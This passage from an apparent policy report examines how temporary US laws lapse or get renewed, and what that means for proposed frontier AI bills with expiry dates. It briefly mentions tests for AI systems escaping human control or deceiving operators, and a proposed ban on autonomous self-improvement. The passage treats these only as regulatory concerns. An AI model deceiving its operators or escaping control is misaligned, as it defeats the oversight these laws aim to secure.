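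The blog also points to the choice of expiry date. As introduced, the House bill would have extended CFATS to September 30, 2025, the end of the government's financial year, when Congress normally has to pass a funding bill. A committee changed the date to July 27, when no such bill is due. In March 2020, Congress had used a must-pass bill, the CARES Act, which was the main pandemic relief law, to extend CFATS for about three months. It then passed the three-year extension that ran out in 2023.

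The duties ended at once. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, told companies in a notice titled *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it could no longer make them report chemicals, accept inspections or carry out their security plans. It encouraged them to keep their security measures and offered voluntary help instead.

Many of the regulated companies wanted the rules back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *230926 H R 4470 CFATS Reauthorization Senate* (2023) urged senators to pass the House bill that September. One reason was that the program checked people against the terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. When CFATS lapsed, the agency was continuously checking about 500,000 people with access to sensitive parts of plants, at a cost of about $500,000 a year. Company representatives and officials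 told GAO that losing these checks was the most serious problem the lapse had caused.

The programme is still discontinued more than three years later. In September 2026 GAO recommended that the agency find a way to offer the checks voluntarily, but the agency rejected this. The agency has never formally assessed how the lapse affected chemical security. Industry support and an almost unanimous House vote did not revive the programme, perhaps because Congress has no event to respond to when the risk of a rare attack rises. The lapse of a duty to guard against AI catastrophes could go unnoticed for the same reason.

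### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It has come up for renewal repeatedly since its original ten-year term ended.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Let it lapse during a government shutdown, then restored it on November 12 |
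| January 30, 2026 | Let it lapse again, then restored it on February 3 |
| September 30, 2026 | Extended it four weeks early, in a funding bill signed on September 2 |
| December 11, 2026 | Had not settled what would follow as of early December |

*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) also counts two lapses. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the move to December 11, and *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) gives the date President Trump signed the bill.

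Both parties support a long renewal. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the law to 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved another. But Paul, who has chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law since 2025, cancelled a meeting at which Peters expected the committee to take up a renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul says he will support a long extension only if it includes his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

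As chair, Paul has been able to block a long renewal, but not to keep short ones out of funding bills, which the whole Senate wants to pass. The law therefore lapsed when Congress failed to pass those bills on time. In November 2026 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in another must-pass bill, the annual defence authorization. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the standoff with Paul continued, and *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) counted 35 groups in the coalition. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, though any senator can still object to quick passage.

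### Two surveillance powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains. The 2024 renewal ran to April 20, 2026, and Congress later moved the date to June 12.

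Section 702 then expired for the first time. The House rejected an extension on June 11, and McDaniel (2026) reports that both chambers repeatedly tried and failed to pass one before members left town. Critics of the programme had long wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, but two other disputes also hindered an extension. Democrats opposed it after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Trump, who had asked for a short extension, made his support depend on an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*.

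The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. That collection did not stop on June 12, because a court had approved a year of surveillance in March 2026 and the law lets existing approvals run to their end. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, made this point before the deadline. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) noted that some lawmakers still worried that companies would challenge their orders in court. Such challenges would run against a 2008 surveillance court ruling that a company still had to obey an order issued under an expired predecessor of Section 702.

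Members probably found it easier to refuse an extension because they knew surveillance would continue. The practical deadline is March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so individual orders could replace only a small part of the programme.

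In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore Section 702, and some members wanted to do so through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it without a proper debate and vote. By November 18 negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the authority was still lapsed as of December 4.

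Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records for national security investigations, lapsed in 2020 even though each chamber passed a version of a renewal bill that year. A funding bill had extended it from December 2019 to March 15, 2020. The House passed a longer renewal by 278 to 136 on March 11, but the Senate did not act on it in time. The Senate approved a 77-day extension the day after the lapse, but the House was away. In May, the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 to 16. Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill before a final vote.

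The lapse of Section 215 weakened the government's powers but did not create an emergency. The FBI could keep using the section in investigations that had begun before the lapse. For new ones, it fell back on an older law that covered only a few kinds of business, such as car rental companies and storage facilities, and on other tools such as grand jury subpoenas.

### Export controls and the internet-tax moratorium

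The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licences for exports with both civilian and military uses. It lapsed in 1994, came back for nine months from November 2000, and lapsed again in August 2001. During both lapses, presidents kept the licensing rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act by declaring a national emergency and renewing it each year. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent replacement as part of the annual defence bill.

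Emergency powers were an imperfect substitute for the expired export statute. Maximum penalties were lower for years, and enforcement agents lost some of their powers. But emergency powers kept the licensing rules in force, so Congress was under little pressure to settle its disagreements and renew the statute. In September 2001 the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a new export law, but the House never voted on it.

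The internet-tax moratorium began in 1998 as a three-year ban on state and local taxes on internet access. It was a form of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, so its expiry would have returned a taxing power to the states. It lapsed for about five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, after which Congress restored it retroactively. Congress passed a long extension in 2007. When that ran out in 2014, Congress extended the moratorium through a series of funding bills, then made it permanent in a trade law signed in February 2016.

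States gained little from the gaps because their legislatures would have had to pass a new tax quickly, knowing that Congress might cancel it. Internet companies and their customers also had a clear interest in the ban. The states that wanted the revenue had no committee chair like Paul who could hold the bill back indefinitely.

### What short extensions lead to

Congress often uses a short extension when it has run out of time or can't agree on a longer renewal. Short extensions led to longer renewals for the PATRIOT Act in late 2005, the chemical programme, the internet-tax moratorium and, in 2024, the Undetectable Firearms Act. Section 215 and Section 702 lapsed after their short extensions. The information-sharing law has lapsed twice and still has no long renewal. Short extensions therefore seem to work best when members need more time to pass something they already want, and less well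 when someone is withholding consent to get something else.

Every short extension also creates another deadline that Congress might miss. If Congress has a 90 percent chance of meeting each deadline, its chance of meeting four in a row is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. The information-sharing law reached four expiry dates in less than 15 months, and Congress missed the first two.

The harm done by a lapse depends on what stops. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Congress can sometimes make a renewal retroactive, as it does with tax breaks, but that can't make up for plant inspections missed during the lapse.

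A longer gap can also make a regulatory programme harder to restart. The agency's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. The lapse can't be the only cause, since most of those staff were still there a year after it, and the agency made large cuts in 2025. Companies told GAO they had lost experienced contacts, and the agency no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form GAO could readily review. If Congress restored CFATS now, the agency would have to rebuild much of the programme.

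### Which points sort the cases

Agenda control and access to a must-pass bill best distinguish the laws that were renewed from those that lapsed. Several of these laws were renewed at earlier expiry dates and later lapsed, which helps rule out other explanations. The expiry of CFATS would have ended the same inspections and deprived the same companies of watchlist checks in 2020 as in 2023, so those effects can't explain why Congress renewed it the first time and not the second. The difference in 2023 was that a senator objected in the last two days and no must-pass bill was due. Section 702 was also about as important to the agencies in 2024, when Congress renewed it, as in 2026, when it didn't.

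It helps if a law's lapse would hurt someone immediately, but that isn't enough to secure renewal. The companies protected by the information-sharing law have lobbied hard and won extensions, though only for months at a time. Chemical companies also lobbied to renew CFATS, but it lapsed. Fallback authority, meaning powers the government keeps after a law expires, doesn't guarantee renewal either. Export controls, Section 215 and Section 702 all had some, and all lapsed. Fallback authority may even make a lapse more likely by making it less painful, but laws can also lapse without it, as CFATS did with only voluntary help to replace it.

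Some cases don't fit this pattern well. The Undetectable Firearms Act was renewed as a standalone bill in 2003 and 2013 because nobody who could have stopped it wanted to. The information-sharing law is in force despite a hostile committee chair. Section 215 lapsed even though it had majorities in both chambers. Congress passed the CARES Act only 12 days later, but that act extended CFATS and left Section 215 out. A must-pass bill therefore helps only if the people writing it agree to include the renewal.

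Agenda control also looks more decisive in hindsight than it would have beforehand. Any failed renewal failed because someone withheld consent, so an analyst can always name that person afterward. Agenda control helps predict a lapse only if the objector is visible before the deadline. The House leaders' opposition to the assault weapons ban was visible well in advance, and so is Paul's to a long renewal of the information-sharing law. But someone judging Section 702 in 2024 could hardly have foreseen that a dispute over Pulte's appointment would help to end it two years later.

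These cases were also handpicked. They include laws close to the assault weapons ban, laws that resemble AI rules and laws known for lapsing, so the share that lapsed is not a reliable estimate of how often laws lapse in general. The cases are not fully independent, since Paul blocked two of the renewals and many of the same critics opposed both surveillance powers. A larger set might show that those who lose out when a law expires matter more than they seem to here.

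| Law and expiry | What stops | Who loses at once | Agenda control | Must-pass bill | Fallback authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | Ban on making and selling certain guns | Few organized interests | House leaders opposed renewal | None carried it | Import limits and state bans | Lapsed |
| Undetectable Firearms Act, 2003 | Ban on guns that evade detectors | Security at airports and other guarded places | Leaders allowed votes | Not needed in 2003; used in 2024 | Bans on taking guns onto aircraft | Renewed, now to 2031 |
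| Massachusetts ban, 2004 | State ban, though the NRA disputed this | Supporters of the ban | Supporters led the legislature | None; paired with licensing changes | Old wording might have survived | Made permanent |
| Chemical security programme, 2023 | Security plans, inspections and watchlist checks | Plants that relied on the checks | One senator blocked quick passage | None due near the date | Voluntary help only | Lapsed; still discontinued in September 2026 |
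| Cyber information-sharing law, 2025 | Legal protection for sharing data | Companies that share data | Committee chair blocks a long renewal | Funding bills | Little | Lapsed twice; in force to December 11, 2026 |
| Section 702, 2026 | Power to obtain new yearly approvals | Almost nobody until March 2027 | Democrats and the president set conditions | Defence bill, months later | Existing approval, then individual court orders | Lapsed; still lapsed on December 4, 2026 |
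| Section 215, 2020 | Broad access to records in new investigations | The FBI | House leaders withdrew the bill after a veto threat | CARES Act left it out | Older, narrower powers | Lapsed |
| Export Administration Act, 2001 | Statute behind export licences | Almost nobody | House never voted on the Senate's bill | Defence bill in 2018 | Emergency powers | Lapsed; replaced permanently in 2018 |
| Internet-tax moratorium, 2014 | Ban on state taxes on internet access | Customers and providers, if states acted | No lasting block | Funding bills | None | Extended, then made permanent in 2016 |

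## Which AI bills and laws carry expiry dates

A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have ended its main frontier AI rules after three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced seven weeks later, would make similar rules permanent. Congress has passed neither. A Senate bill from 2025 would end its AI testing programme after seven years. Utah has already renewed an AI law that was about to expire.

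### The June draft's three-year limits

The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It put a three-year limit on five sets of provisions:

- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI systems, which the draft would have established by statute
- duties on frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents, and on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk
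- a requirement that those large developers hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by CAISI, to audit them every six months
- preemption of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models
- grants for people who maintain critical open-source software, and a duty on large developers to give them access to certain models

All five are hard expiries.

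The three years would run from enactment, but most of the duties would start later. If the president signed the draft on January 1, 2027, large developers would have until January 1, 2028 to publish their plans and hire a licensed auditor. Further audits would be due in July 2028, January 2029 and July 2029. The fifth audit would be due on January 1, 2030, the day the requirement ended.

CAISI's director would have to report to Congress every January from 2028 on safety incidents, gaps in the office's legal powers and recommended changes. The 2028 report would come too early to draw on many audits, and the 2030 report would arrive on the expiry date, so Congress would have to base its renewal decision mainly on the January 2029 report.

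The draft did not require a recommendation on whether to renew the audits, although it required one for a prize contest on forecasting AI's effects on jobs, due two years before the contest ended. A programme of official job forecasts would be reviewed before it ended in its fifth year, and the government would have to keep scoring its forecasts until the tenth year.

Four of the five limits apply "unless Congress acts to reauthorize" the section before the date. The clause on CAISI lacks those words, but this makes no practical difference, since Congress can extend or revive any section by passing a law. The links between the sections matter more, because CAISI's director would license the auditors. If Congress renewed only the audit requirement, it would also have to find another official to issue the licences.

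### What would remain after three years

Preemption would expire on the same day as the federal duties, so states could again regulate model development. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, preemption would probably most affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the draft appeared, also requires independent audits but has no licensing system for auditors.

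A state that had kept its law on the books could presumably enforce it again, while a state that had repealed its law would have to pass a new one. State law would therefore be a fallback for much of what the federal rules had required. But each section of the draft has its own expiry clause, so Congress could renew preemption and let the audits lapse. Developers would then face neither federal audits nor state rules on how they develop models.

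The federal government would also keep its export-control powers, which have rested on a permanent statute since 2018. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government used them on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to comply. Export controls can therefore take a model off the market, but they are a poor substitute for regular audits.

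CAISI might survive in some form. It already operates without a statute of its own, and the Commerce Department could try to run it that way again if Congress provided the money. But funding might not be enough, because the draft's clause terminating CAISI could count as a sign that Congress meant the programme to end.

Expiry would also cut short some provisions that need to last longer than three years. The draft requires developers and auditors to keep audit records for five years, but the section containing that duty would expire after three. The same section exempts audit reports from public-records requests and shields licensed auditors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they audited. After the section expired, the government would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep old reports confidential, and courts might have to decide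 whether auditors were still immune. Penalties are more secure, because a general federal statute preserves any liability a company incurred under a temporary law before that law expired.

### The parts of the draft with no expiry date

The draft set no expiry date for its protection of employees who report violations of federal AI law, its higher penalties for fraud committed with AI, or its rule that employers must disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists separate whistleblower and fraud bills among those the sponsors folded into the draft. That may be why these provisions lack the three-year limit.

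The whistleblower protection would cover less after three years, because it applies to reports about violations of federal law on AI, and the transparency and audit duties would no longer be part of that law. An employee who revealed in the fourth year that a developer had abandoned its safety plan might have no federal violation to report.

Representative Lori Trahan's official *Section-by-Section Summary* notes the three-year limit on preemption but omits the expiry dates for CAISI, the transparency duties and the audits. Someone who read only the summary could have concluded that the federal rules were permanent and that only the restriction on states was temporary.

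The sponsors' June announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), gives no reason for the three-year limits. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, came closest to giving one, saying it "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve". The three-year limit on preemption may also have been a concession to people who wanted states to keep regulating AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the preemption proposal.

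The Cato Institute liked much of the draft but thought the expiry dates were perhaps its greatest weakness. It objected that the draft would build a complex system to guide the industry for years and then leave that system's survival to the politics of the moment. Companies and auditors would also have to invest in a system that might require only four or five rounds of audits.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the dates

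Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, or FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The bill sets no expiry date for its duties on developers, its licensing of IVOs or its preemption of state law.

The bill sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. Licensed IVOs would assess whether the safety measures were adequate, but only at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

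The FRONTIER Act relies on regular agency reviews to keep its rules up to date. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the requirements for safety plans at least once a year. At least every two years, the under secretary would also review the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers.

The under secretary could raise these thresholds to release companies from the rules as the industry grew, but could not lower them to cover smaller developers. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law. The June draft would have given Congress a fixed date for reconsidering such questions, at the risk of losing the rules altogether.

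Only emergency orders lapse under the FRONTIER Act. A provisional order ends after 45 days and a final order after 90, although the government can renew a final order by making a new finding. The power to issue these orders is permanent, and renewing one does not require a vote in Congress.

The sponsors dropped the three-year limits, but their July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention expiry dates. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve the June draft, but did not say which changes they had asked for. Removing the dates gave supporters of federal oversight permanent duties and gave companies that wanted a single national standard permanent preemption. That would be a natural trade, but the announcement does not describe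 it as one.

The change also reverses what happens to the states if Congress does nothing. Under the June draft, they would regain their power over model development after three years, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would regain the powers it preempts only if Congress passed a new law.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would estimate how likely a system is to escape human control, deceive its operators or cause other serious harm. The programme would end seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress".

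Developers' duties are in a separate section with no expiry date. A developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over material on request, such as its code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

The duties would lose their force when the programme ended. A developer can't take part in a programme that no longer exists, and the department could request only the material it needed to run the programme. The ban on deployment is harder to interpret because it applies to anyone who has not met the duty to take part. Read literally, it could forbid all deployment once taking part became impossible. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would turn the end of a testing programme into a ban on the most advanced AI.

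The bill would use the seven years to prepare a permanent system. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight of advanced AI, including recommended standards and licensing requirements, and then update it at least once a year. Congress would therefore have a proposed replacement about six years before the programme ended, but the bill would not require Congress to act on it. The law that created the 1994 assault weapons ban also required a study, but not a plan to replace the ban.

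S. 2938 does not preempt state laws, so they would apply both during the bill's seven-year term and afterwards. A lapse would end federal testing under the bill without changing what states could do.

### The proposed moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, negotiators later proposed five years as a compromise. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

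An expiry date on a federal measure that blocks state AI laws has the opposite effect of one on a licensing or audit duty, because if Congress does nothing, states can regulate AI again. People who want states to regulate AI would therefore prefer an early date, and companies that want relief from state laws would prefer a late one.

The preemption in the June 2026 draft was shorter and narrower than the moratorium. It covered only laws aimed at model development, and left states free to regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it. Development may be hard to separate from deployment and use. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. Until courts settled such cases, states would not know exactly which powers they had lost and would regain when the preemption expired.

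### Laws already in force

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was set to expire a year later. It required businesses to tell consumers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and required members of licensed professions to say so at the outset. The act also created a state AI office and let companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules.

In 2025, before the act expired, the legislature postponed its repeal to July 2027. In the same session, it also narrowed the disclosure duty. A consumer's request now has to be clear and unambiguous, and professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

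Utah therefore renewed an AI duty that would otherwise have expired automatically, but weakened it. An expiry date can produce this kind of bargain, though legislators could also have narrowed a permanent law. If the act lapses in 2027, Utah's general law against deceptive business practices will still apply to companies that use AI.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which coordinates AI research across federal agencies, is due to end in January 2031, ten years after Congress created it. Its expiry would not change any company's duties, and agencies could continue their research under their own statutes.

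| Bill or law | What ends | When | What law remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft: federal rules | CAISI's statute, transparency duties and IVO audits | Three years after enactment | State laws, if preemption also lapses; export controls |
| June 2026 draft: preemption | Ban on state laws aimed at model development | Three years after enactment | States can regulate development again |
| June 2026 draft: whistleblower protection, fraud penalties and layoff notices | Nothing | No expiry date | These provisions continue |
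| FRONTIER Act: main rules | Nothing | No expiry date | Duties, IVO licensing and preemption continue |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Each individual order | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, unless renewed | The act's permanent rules and the power to issue new orders |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Testing programme and, in practice, the duties that depend on it | Seven years after enactment | State laws |
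| 2025 moratorium, removed by the Senate | Ban on enforcing most state AI laws | Ten years, then five in a proposed compromise | States can enforce their AI laws again |
| Utah's 2024 AI law | Disclosure duty, state AI office and testing scheme | May 2025, later moved to July 2027 | General consumer protection law |
| National AI Initiative | Coordination of federal AI research | January 2031 | Agencies' own research statutes |

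## Whether a time-limited frontier AI rule would lapse

If Congress passed the June 2026 draft in 2027, its duties on developers would be about as likely to lapse in 2030 as to be renewed. The draft's preemption of state law would expire on the same day, so developers would lose a benefit if the law lapsed, unlike gun makers in 2004. If only the duties expired, they would be about twice as likely to lapse as to be renewed. Permanent duties would have perhaps a 5 percent chance of ending by 2030.

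Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the draft's sponsors, have since dropped the expiry dates. The dates could easily return, because they are an obvious concession to a senator who doubts the bill, like the one Feinstein offered in 1993.

### Three years from a 2027 signature

Suppose the president signs the draft on July 1, 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | CAISI, the federal office that would license the auditors, sends Congress its first report |
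| July 1, 2028 | First audits due |
| November 7, 2028 | Voters elect a president, the whole House and a third of the Senate |
| January 2029 | A new Congress and president take office; second audits and second CAISI report due |
| July 2029 | Third audits due |
| September 30, 2029 | Last fiscal year of CAISI's authorized funding ends |
| January 2030 | Fourth audits and third CAISI report due |
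| July 1, 2030 | Duties, CAISI's statute and preemption all expire; fifth audits due |
| November 5, 2030 | Midterm elections |

Developers would complete four rounds of audits before the duty ended. CAISI's January 2030 report could draw on three of them and would leave Congress at most six months to act. Congress would need to address the office's funding even earlier, since the draft authorizes $100 million a year only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to Roll Call. Congress could still fund the office after that soft expiry, until the hard expiry nine months later.

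The expiry date would depend on the day the president signed the draft into law. A July 1 expiry would fall between must-pass bills, as the chemical security programme's July 27 expiry did in 2023. If the draft instead became law as part of the annual defence bill in December 2027, it would expire in December 2030, when Congress would normally be finishing another defence bill.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so another president would decide whether to sign a renewal. The Senate's membership is more predictable. Barring deaths and resignations, the senators elected in 2024 and 2026 will hold 66 of the 100 seats until after July 2030, so they would still be in office to vote on renewal.

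If the rule passed in 2027, it would have cleared every veto point once, but a renewal bill would lack some of the original's attractions. The draft would also extend the cyber information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035 and fund AI education, neither with a three-year limit. NetChoice, a tech industry group, told Roll Call that it liked the education and workforce provisions but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". By 2030 it would already have the provisions it liked. The assault weapons ban had the same problem in 2004, because renewal did not come with the money for police and prisons that had helped pass the ban in 1994.

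### Who would have to agree

In September 2026 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI. But they would control the House in 2030 only if they kept it in 2028. Some Democrats also think the draft is too weak. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

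Senate Democrats also want something stronger. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI that supports independent evaluation of AI systems (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). His letter also said the Senate should consider banning AI systems from autonomously improving themselves. Van Hollen responded with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026). A leader elected on such promises would be unlikely to block a vote on renewal, but might not be satisfied with the 2027 rules.

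The hardest approval to get would be the sixtieth vote in the Senate. The most serious Senate talks of 2026 involved Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their proposal, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

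Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and its likely next chair, was not in the talks. She opposes a light-touch law and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the Senate bill the most likely route to action that year, but less than three weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

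At least four Republican senators have backed some kind of federal AI safety law, which is the number 56 Democrats would need to end a filibuster, but they have backed different laws. Thune and Cruz want to override state laws, Josh Hawley wants a federal testing programme that leaves those laws alone, and Chuck Grassley has a bill to protect whistleblowers. Of these four, only Cruz and Hawley have terms that run past July 2030. Liberal senators who dislike preemption could also filibuster a renewal that Cruz supported.

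Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" in September and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In November, Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His position matters a great deal for whether the draft could pass in 2027, but only indirectly for renewal, which would depend on the winner of the 2028 election.

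Public support may not be enough to get a frontier AI rule renewed. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. But strong public support for renewing the assault weapons ban did not produce a House vote in 2004. A renewal fight would also be about how often to audit a developer or whether to override a state law, and general support for guardrails doesn't settle those questions.

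### If only the duties expired

A bill could make preemption permanent and apply the three-year limit only to the duties. Developers that disliked the audits could then wait for them to end, and states could not replace them with their own. This version most resembles the assault weapons ban, because opponents would need to block renewal at only one veto point.

Opponents could also use the deadline to bargain. They might ask for annual audits instead of six-monthly ones, or for lower fines than the draft's maximum of $1 million a day. Supporters would have reason to agree, since otherwise there would be no rules at either level.

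Some developers might still want the audits to continue. The Cato Institute argues that independent auditors could protect companies from a government that used unfounded safety claims to block the models of firms it disliked. This is a practical concern, since the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But a company can hire an auditor without being legally required to, so this is a weaker reason to lobby than the threat of new state rules.

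### If only preemption expired

If the duties were permanent and the preemption temporary, developers would be the ones asking Congress to act, while states and their allies could wait. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defended temporary preemption in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), arguing that it would force Congress "to remain engaged" as the technology and the case law changed.

Supporters of state regulation, whose resistance defeated the 2025 moratorium in the Senate, have continued to oppose preemption. When the moratorium's backers looked to add it to the annual defence bill that November, a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged the leaders of both parties to keep it out. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, called the draft's preemption a "generational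 mistake".

However, the moratorium on state AI laws would have replaced them with almost nothing, while this version would leave federal duties in place, so opponents might be more willing to bargain. Congress kept renewing the internet-tax moratorium, but states would gain more from a lapse of this rule because several already have AI laws they could enforce.

### If both expired together

Under the June draft, a lapse would end federal audits and let state laws on model development apply again. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact one. Developers would want Congress to renew the preemption of state laws, and supporters of federal oversight would want it to renew the federal duties, so the two sides could bargain over renewing both.

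That trade works only if both sides prefer the federal package to the state laws that would return. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and the federal rules are at 6. Developers dislike strict rules but value a single national standard as much as two points of leniency, so they want renewal if state laws would be stricter than 4. Supporters of oversight like strict rules and think a federal regulator's expertise is worth one extra point of strictness, so they want renewal if state laws would be weaker than 7. Both sides therefore want renewal only if state laws would fall between 4 and 7. Outside that range, one side would prefer to let the federal rules lapse.

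Today's state laws may be near the weak end of the range. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that legislators removed mandatory third-party evaluation from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, observes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan. Illinois does require audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law sets only vague standards for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A developer facing only these three laws might prefer them to a federal rule under which licensed auditors visit twice a year.

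Developers have more to fear from laws states have not yet passed. Bullock predicts that growing risks will lead states to adopt rules between 2027 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would stop such rules from taking effect if they specifically regulated model development, but a legislature could try to pass one that would take effect when preemption ended. A strict California law of this kind would give developers a strong reason to seek to renew preemption before July 2030.

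Preemption may also cover more than the three frontier laws. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a law does, not only at how a legislature words it. If so, the draft would displace parts of a Texas law on AI-generated child abuse material, a Colorado law on automated decisions and perhaps many state rules on chatbots for children. Developers would then have more to lose from a lapse, but child safety advocates, whom members of Congress find it hard to vote against, would have more reason to want one.

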